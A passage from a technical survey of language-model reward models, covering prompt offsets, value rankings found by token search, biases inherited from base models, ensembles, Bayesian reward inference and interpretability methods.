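| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

The two largest losses are for models trained on pairs, whose training objective does not determine the offset. This shows that such an offset can still be useful in practice. The models differ in many other ways, so we cannot conclude that training on pairs produces better offsets.

Centring did harm because some prompts had better responses than others. A centred score measures how much better a response is than a typical response to the same prompt, so a mediocre response can score well if the typical one is bad. Centring removed between 29 and 102 responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and added between 28 and 91 from the third with the worst-rated.

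The loss appeared at every share of responses tested, from keeping 10 percent to keeping 70 percent. It also appeared for two closed models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.098 points) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.215 points). On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, centring lowered the pass rate by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. The results were weaker for news summaries. Five of the six reward models selected worse summaries after centring, though one of those losses could be chance, and the sixth, ArmoRM, did slightly better.

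### Training with and without the prompt average

The centring experiment changes the scores of finished reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether teaching a model the right average for each prompt improves selection. When a reward model learns from ratings, its mean squared error on the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

Here eⱼ is the score of response j minus its rating, ē is the average of these errors, and r̄ and h̄ are the average score and rating for the prompt. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 2 and 0, the first part is zero because the scores differ by the same amount as the ratings. The second part is 4 because both scores are 2 points too low. Only the second part depends on the prompt offset.

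They trained three versions of the same network. One used both parts, another used the second part with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and the third left out the second part. The versions otherwise had the same starting network, data and number of training steps. The table shows results for Qwen3 networks of two sizes on 1,123 new HelpSteer prompts, averaged over five training runs.

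| Network | Training target for the prompt average | Helpfulness of selected responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

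The correct averages improved selection in every run, by about 0.1 points. At both sizes, the version without a target for the average was the most accurate within prompts but selected worse responses than the version with the correct averages. A developer who chose between them with a standard benchmark would therefore pick the worse one for filtering.

A second experiment used networks trained on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later data set. At the larger size, the network with correct averages selected responses rated 3.22, compared with 3.04 for one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Their accuracy within prompts was similar, at 68.1 and 66.8 percent.

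Labels that rate each response on its own can also determine the offset. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) train reward models on feedback from real conversations instead of preference pairs, and report results comparable to or better than those of conventional reward models. In the Poolwise test, the 8-billion-parameter version selected responses rated 3.24 and lost 0.165 points after centring. It did no better at selecting responses than the six main models, although its training was meant to make scores comparable across prompts.

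Better selection may not lead to a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train a small model on data filtered by the original scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. The two data sets shared less than a third of their combined responses, but the researchers found no difference between the resulting models. The automated judgments often changed when the order of the two responses changed, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

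### Why an unconstrained offset can be informative

The offset is useful even though the loss does not determine it, because a network cannot easily learn a separate offset for every prompt. It scores all prompts with the same parameters, so what it learns from one comparison affects its scores on other prompts.

A very simple reward model might only count how many of the user's requests a response ignores and multiply that count by an adjustable number. Training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt might set that number to −1. The model's scores would then be comparable across prompts, even though no labeller had compared responses to different prompts. Adding an arbitrary offset to each prompt's scores would fit the data equally well, but this model cannot represent such offsets.

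Real reward models are far more flexible, so they could represent many different offsets. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) speculate about two reasons why training might still produce a common scale. Training sets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may favour general rules over separate ones for each prompt. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

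Their experiment shows that a reward model's average score for a prompt is far from arbitrary. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts about coding, mathematics, following instructions and general conversation. Three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored the responses, and a linear formula then predicted the average score from a numerical summary of the prompt alone. For one of the reward models, the formula explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses.

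A predictable offset isn't necessarily correct, since a reward model that gave every coding prompt an extra 5 points would also have a predictable offset. Hasanaliyev and colleagues use their predictions to send each prompt to the language model likely to answer it best. This doesn't test whether the offset is correct either, because the offset adds the same amount to every language model's average reward on a given prompt and cancels when the models are compared.

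The Poolwise networks trained on preference pairs give stronger evidence that the offset can be useful. The loss for one version contained only differences between responses to the same prompt, so training did not constrain the offset. Centring that version's scores still lowered the helpfulness of its selection from 3.18 to 3.02. The drop was smaller, at 0.07 points, for the version that had learned shuffled averages. The unconstrained network had therefore learned something useful about the quality of responses to different prompts without being directly trained to do so.

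Much of this information seems to come from comparing the response with its prompt. Across HelpSteer prompts, the released reward models' average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The scores still varied a lot across the original prompts, but this variation now had little relation to quality.

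Human ratings also leave much of the offsets unexplained. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six reward models' scores, but for almost none of the variance in human ratings. For example, 17 released models all gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, although human ratings showed no clear difference. Someone comparing average scores by topic could mistake an effect of prompt length for a preference about the topic.

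An offset that works in one data set may not work in another. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. In the other half, the same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent, but on HelpSteer2 they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models.

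## Reading values from ten open reward models

Prompt offsets make it unsafe to compare a reward model's scores across prompts, but they do not change the order of the answers to a single prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used such orderings to look for values in ten open reward models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer.

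Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single score. Six of the ten models used a version of Meta's Llama 3 as their base, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The other four used Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. The tokens include words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. The ten models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all did well on RewardBench.

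The search covers every one-token answer but does not extend far beyond that, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

### Love, freedom and fragments of code

The table shows the results for two models from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data.

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest-scoring answers | "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" | "freedom", "love", "life", "imagination" |
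| Highest score | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Among the lowest-scoring answers | Words for violent crimes, slurs, "Hitler" | Code fragments, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |
| Lowest score | −9.6 | −11.4 |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own.)

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues also ranked more than 7,000 entries from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or ideas they rank higher. "Unconditional love" came top in five of the models, "Sports bra" in one and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another. The average Kendall correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55. This correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two models agreed on about 78 percent of pairs on average. The models and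 the website's visitors agreed on about 65 percent of pairs. The comparison with visitors is rough because they were not a representative sample, saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

No prompt offset or change of scale could produce the disagreement between the models. Two reward models can therefore both do well on a standard benchmark and still rank one-word answers very differently.

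### Which findings survive the invariances

Some numbers from the search are less reliable than the rankings. Skywork released two versions of a reward model based on Gemma, and their average scores over the tokens that all ten models share were −9.3 and −30.4. A prompt offset of about 21 points in one of them would account for the whole difference. The table shows which kinds of observation stay true after three changes to one model's scores.

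| Observation | Adding a prompt offset | Multiplying all scores by a positive constant | Applying a different increasing function for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" ranks above "freedom" for one prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For one prompt, a few answers score far above the rest | Yes | Yes | No |
| The best answer to one prompt outscores the best answer to another | No | Yes | No |
| One model's average score is higher than another's | No | No | No |

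In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few scored much higher than average. Adding a constant to every score or changing the scale doesn't remove this skew, but the skew does depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. If labellers' attention varies from one comparison to the next, the preference data may determine only the order of the scores, not the relative sizes of these gaps.

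Christian and colleagues repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", using dictionaries that rate how positive or negative each word is. For the "best" prompt, scores rose more steeply with the rating among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For the "worst" prompt, scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five models showed this clearly. Each comparison is within one prompt, so a constant added to all of that prompt's scores cannot explain these results.

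They suggest that asking labellers which response is better, rather than which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to harm. The experiment does not test this, because it changed the question put to the reward models, not the one put to labellers. The suggestion is still plausible, because people weigh good and bad features differently under the two questions.

"Sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both, so one ranking was not the reverse of the other. A score therefore measures how well a response answers the prompt, rather than how good the named thing is. It is risky to read a ranking for one prompt as a list of what the reward model values.

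The results for longer answers show how comparing scores across prompts can mislead. The researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower a response's score. In the Gemma-based model from the first table, the best three-token answer it found scored 9.4 for the "greatest" prompt and 4.6 for the "worst" prompt. The researchers suggest that a general avoidance of negative sentiment may explain such patterns, but a prompt offset of 4.8 would explain the difference equally well.

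Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The association was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The association remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". This comparison is also within prompts, so offsets and rescaling don't affect it.

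A possible cause is that the word frequencies the base model learned affect the reward. This could matter in KL-regularised training because the reference model already makes common words more likely, so a reward that is also higher for those words would count their frequency twice. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

**Identity groups.** Some of the lowest-scoring answers to "greatest thing ever" were names for groups of people. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score for the Llama-based model in the first table, and "blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma-based one. Both terms can sound hostile, which may explain part of their low scores. But the neutral "Black people" had an average rank of 6,591 across the models on the EloEverything entries, compared with 203 among the website's visitors.

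Offset and scale do not explain these low ranks. Reversing the prompt helps to test whether they show hostility. If the low ranks reflected hostility towards a group, its name should score well as an answer to "worst thing ever". In the searches for short, low-scoring answers, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring results for both questions. This fits avoidance of the word better than a judgment about the people. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mostly in rejected responses, because developers collect many examples of abuse to teach models to be harmless. Avoidance can still do damage, since a language model trained on such a reward may learn not to mention these groups even where it would be appropriate.

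### How much depends on the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that the base model affects the ranking. To test this across all ten models, Christian and colleagues checked whether pairs of models with similar rankings also had the same base model, the same developer, a similar size or a similar place on RewardBench. Each factor alone was associated with similar rankings. According to their later work, the base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance in rank differences.

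That figure does not isolate the base model's contribution. When the researchers put all four factors into one regression, RewardBench rank accounted for almost all of the explained variance. In the best-fitting regression, the coefficient was 0.69 for RewardBench rank and 0.05 for the base model. Rank and base model are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked in the top five and all six Llama-based models ranked between tenth and twentieth. The ten models also differ in data and training methods, so the association alone cannot show that the base model causes the difference.

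In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with more prompts and a more precise hypothesis. They used a dictionary from psychology that separates agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), from communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). They then used ten leading reward models to score 263 words on 27 versions of the "greatest thing" prompt and 27 of the "worst thing" prompt.

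For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Psychologists would call this a medium effect, but the two groups still overlap a lot.

The preference is also only relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Since they too had more communion words than agency words at the top, it would be wrong to say that Llama-based reward models value freedom above love in general.

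The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did for positive prompts, but lower for negative prompts such as "worst thing ever". This reversal is expected if agency words fit "greatest" better and "worst" less well in the Llama-based models, but not if those models give agency words high scores whatever the question. A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. The ranking of words about care also reversed, with the Gemma-based models placing them higher for positive prompts and lower for negative ones. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families was in the same direction for both kinds of prompt, so a preference for those values does not explain it.

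### The same difference before reward training

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in their base models. The researchers measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to produce each of 82 nouns from the dictionary in answer to the 54 prompts. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

They then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. Just as DPO yields an implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities gives a reward that would turn one model into the other, up to a prompt offset. In practice, the raw ratio produces strange results, because a token that both models almost never use can have a huge ratio. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models:

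½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama. Suppose Gemma answers "freedom" 10 percent of the time and Llama 40 percent. The log ratio is 1.39 and the weighted score is 0.35. A piece of code whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a larger log ratio, 4.6, but a weighted score of only 0.0002.

For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

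The weighted score is good for finding where two language models differ most, but it is no longer equivalent to the implicit reward. The weight differs by token, so it can change the order of answers. Training Gemma on the weighted scores would not turn it into Llama. Adding a prompt offset before weighting could also change the order, so the result depends on the choice to set this offset to zero.

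### Training on identical data

Christian and colleagues tested whether the base model causes the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The two models in each pair had the same preference data, loss function and training settings. The data came from two collections that do not overlap, Skywork and Unified Feedback. Skywork has about 77,000 comparisons, and they took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

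In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models' rankings narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps and then stayed roughly constant. As expected, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy".

| Preference data | Base models compared | Gap in agency and communion rankings |
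|---|---|---|
| 77,000 comparisons | Llama and Gemma | Narrowed early but did not close |
| About 100,000 comparisons | Llama and Gemma | Much reduced |
| About 100,000 comparisons | Qwen and either of the others | Did not close |
| More than 630,000 comparisons, in separately trained models | Llama and Gemma | Still large |

The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. The researchers estimate that reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma takes at least about 100,000 comparisons. The reward model trained from Qwen2.5, a base model from Alibaba, was an exception. It favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its difference from the others did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown.

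The results from models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons do not establish that the base model's preferences would survive any realistic amount of data. Yang and colleagues trained these models in 2024 with a method that keeps the base model's original output layer and adds a penalty to preserve its ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this method may also preserve the base model's preferences. The "love" and "freedom" models in the first table belong to this family, so the training method may have made the most striking contrast unusually strong.

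*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence from language models. The researchers had models choose what to say about things such as a friend's disappointing cake, then used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained language models with every combination of two base models, two feedback data sets and two training methods. Most of the change in these weights happened in the first quarter of training, and the base model appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the method did. The study shows that a base model's tendencies can persist through preference training, but it tested policies, not reward models, so it doesn't show that those tendencies pass through a reward model.

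### Inherited values or missing evidence

Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit values from pretraining. The same results could also mean that the preference data contain almost no evidence about whether "love" or "freedom" is the better one-word answer, so something else must determine which scores higher. Labellers mostly compare full responses to practical requests, so a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever may lie outside the support of the data, the range of inputs they cover.

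A very small reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores each response as

r = a × accuracy + b × warmth,

where training adjusts the numbers a and b. With the Bradley–Terry loss, each comparison changes b in proportion to the difference in warmth between the two responses. If the responses in every training pair are equally warm, that difference is always zero and b never moves. Let one model start with b = 0.5 and another with b = −0.5, and let them be identical otherwise. After training, they fit the data equally well and agree on every comparison in it. If "love" has a warmth of 1 and "freedom" has 0, and both are equally accurate, the first model predicts that labellers prefer "love" 62 percent of the time, and the second predicts 38 percent.

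The difference comes entirely from the starting values, which for a real reward model come from the base model. If a few training pairs did differ in warmth, both models would move slowly towards the value that fits the labellers, and the gap between them would shrink as the data grew, as it did for Llama and Gemma.

The two readings are therefore compatible, because the data leave the ranking open and an inherited preference settles it. If that preference also affects the reward model's scores for ordinary responses, a developer who trains with the reward model will pass the preference on. If it shows up only for inputs that the data never cover, it is weak evidence of how the reward model will judge a recipe or a piece of code. In either case, it is weak evidence of what the labellers valued.

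The controlled runs used the same data and training settings, so the difference in rankings must come from the base models. The Gemma-based model ranked love above freedom, but it would be wrong to conclude from this alone that its labellers did too, because the same labels led to a different ranking with Llama.

The runs do not show which feature of the base models is responsible for the difference, because Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data. The pretrained versions already show the difference, which points to the pretraining stage but not to particular texts. The runs also do not show that the ambiguity would remain with unlimited data, which is what partial identifiability strictly means. That the gap narrows with more data suggests that the comparisons contain some relevant evidence, and that part of the gap is due to having too few of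 them.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to longer responses. The rankings are consistent across 54 wordings of the prompt, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on the exact phrasing, but all 54 ask for one word about the best or worst thing. Christian and colleagues note that searches for longer answers in the earlier study gave similar results, which they call preliminary evidence. Those searches also showed that scores can become very strange outside the support. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the word "LIFE" with a formatting mark before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4 in the small Gemma-based model, about twice the highest score of any single token, and the two added marks affected the score more than the choice between "love" and "hope" did.

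A more direct test would be to ask people to compare one-word answers and add those comparisons to the training data. If the gap then closed quickly, the lack of such comparisons would be the main explanation. To find out whether the preference matters in practice, one could train two copies of the same language model, one against a Llama-based reward model and the other against a Gemma-based one, and compare their ordinary responses.

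### Ensembles and shared starting points

When the data don't determine a ranking, developers would like the reward model to show uncertainty instead of giving one confident answer. An early approach was to train an ensemble of several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different rewards once a policy had moved away from that data. Ensembles reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them, because all the members sometimes shared the same flaw. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in later training.

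In the model with accuracy and warmth, if every ensemble member starts with b = 0.5, they all prefer "love" and the ensemble appears certain, although the data contain no evidence either way. Members with different starting values would disagree. An ensemble built from one base model can therefore miss the ambiguity that the controlled runs revealed, while one that includes Llama, Gemma and Qwen is more likely to expose it. Even then, agreement might only mean that all three base models learned from similar texts.

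A developer using an ensemble also has to account for differences in offset and scale between the reward models. The average scores of the two Skywork versions differ by 21 points, so measuring disagreement with raw scores would show it everywhere, even where the rankings are identical. Comparing ranks, or rescaled score differences between responses to the same prompt, avoids this.

### A distribution over rewards

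An ensemble gives a handful of reward functions, whereas a Bayesian method assigns a probability to every reward function in a chosen family. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies a Bayesian method to language models. It uses a language model's responses before and after preference training to infer what reward could explain the change, rather than inspecting an existing reward model.

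In the main experiment, the researchers trained language models to avoid toxic text, using the score of a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they paired a response from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's response as preferred. The inferred reward of a response o is

R(o) = θ · φ(o),

where φ(o) is a fixed list of numbers that a language model computes from the response, and θ is a list of weights to be learned. They began with a broad distribution over the weights, centred on zero, and used the Bradley–Terry model to update it in five rounds with new data each time. The result is called the posterior distribution.

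With Llama-3.2-1B, the posterior narrowed in every round. The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text well, with a Cohen's d of 1.3 for this model and 1.8 for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers trained the original language model on the average reward from the first round, it learned to produce broken, repetitive text that scored well. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

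This is good evidence that the inferred reward is adequate for that use. It does not show that the method recovered the true reward, because different rewards can train the same policy. The posterior is also narrow partly because of the method's assumptions. The method assumes that the reward depends only on the response, which rules out arbitrary offsets for each prompt, and a constant in the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the reward's scale. The method also treats the trained model's responses as preferred by definition, so it does not address an expert who plans in an unknown way.

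The posterior is most useful for inputs that the data do not cover. In the small example, if no training pair differs in warmth, the posterior for b stays as broad as the prior. The method would then leave open whether "love" or "freedom" is better, whereas an ordinary reward model would score one higher. Bou and colleagues found that uncertainty about a response's reward rose with its distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Part of this correlation is built in, because the variance of θ · φ(o) grows with the square of the feature values, which are largest for unusual responses. The result supports using the uncertainty to flag unfamiliar text, but it is weaker evidence that the uncertainty measures how wrong the reward might be there.

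The posterior is also conditional on the features φ. If a base model represents two kinds of response in nearly the same way, no set of weights can distinguish them, and the posterior's uncertainty will not reflect this. Running the method with several base models would help show how much the results depend on the features.

### Inside the reward head

Another response is to look for the source of a score inside the network. Nadaf used the reward-lens library to split scores into contributions from internal components. The library measures each contribution along the reward head, the list of weights that turns the network's last internal state into a score. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last block's feed-forward layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both the Skywork model and ArmoRM. This suggests the reward arises at the end of the network.

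One pair of responses about helpfulness shows why these contributions were a poor guide to what the score depended on. The last feed-forward layer of the Skywork model contributed 5.6 points to the difference in score, the most of any part, but swapping its activity between the two responses had almost no effect. The first feed-forward layer had an unremarkable contribution, but swapping its activity changed the score by 30 points because all later layers depend on it. A contribution shows where the network adds to the score, which may be far from where it computes the reason for it. Nadaf tested only one pair per category, so the figures may not be typical.

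Offsets and scale do not affect attribution if the user looks at each part's share of the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Attribution does not address the ambiguity outside the support of the training data. It describes one learned reward in detail, and the description would look equally precise whether a preference came from 100,000 labels or from the base model.

The library can also test named concepts. Nadaf derived a direction in the network's internal state for each of six concepts by contrasting pairs of texts, then added each direction to the state and measured the change in score. In the Skywork model, adding the confidence direction raised the score by about 0.77 points per unit, and adding the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. All six directions raised the score, so they may share some general property of responses that the model scores highly.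 Someone who saw only the result for confidence or hedging might instead conclude that the model rewards that trait in particular.

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer division. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* trains one on general text, inserts it halfway through a Llama model and discards the later layers. The reward is then a weighted sum of the active features, at most 192 out of about 65,000 in the larger version. A language model writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

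A feature's weight may reflect the type of prompt rather than a preference between responses. If both responses to a mathematical question activate the calculation feature equally, the feature adds the same amount to both scores, so comparing them provides no evidence about the size of its weight. A positive weight may therefore mean only that mathematical prompts get higher scores. To find out whether the reward model favours calculations in a response, one has to check whether the feature is more active in the higher-scoring of two responses to the same prompt. Even a clear result would not show how much of the preference came from the labellers, because the features come from the base model's representation of general text.
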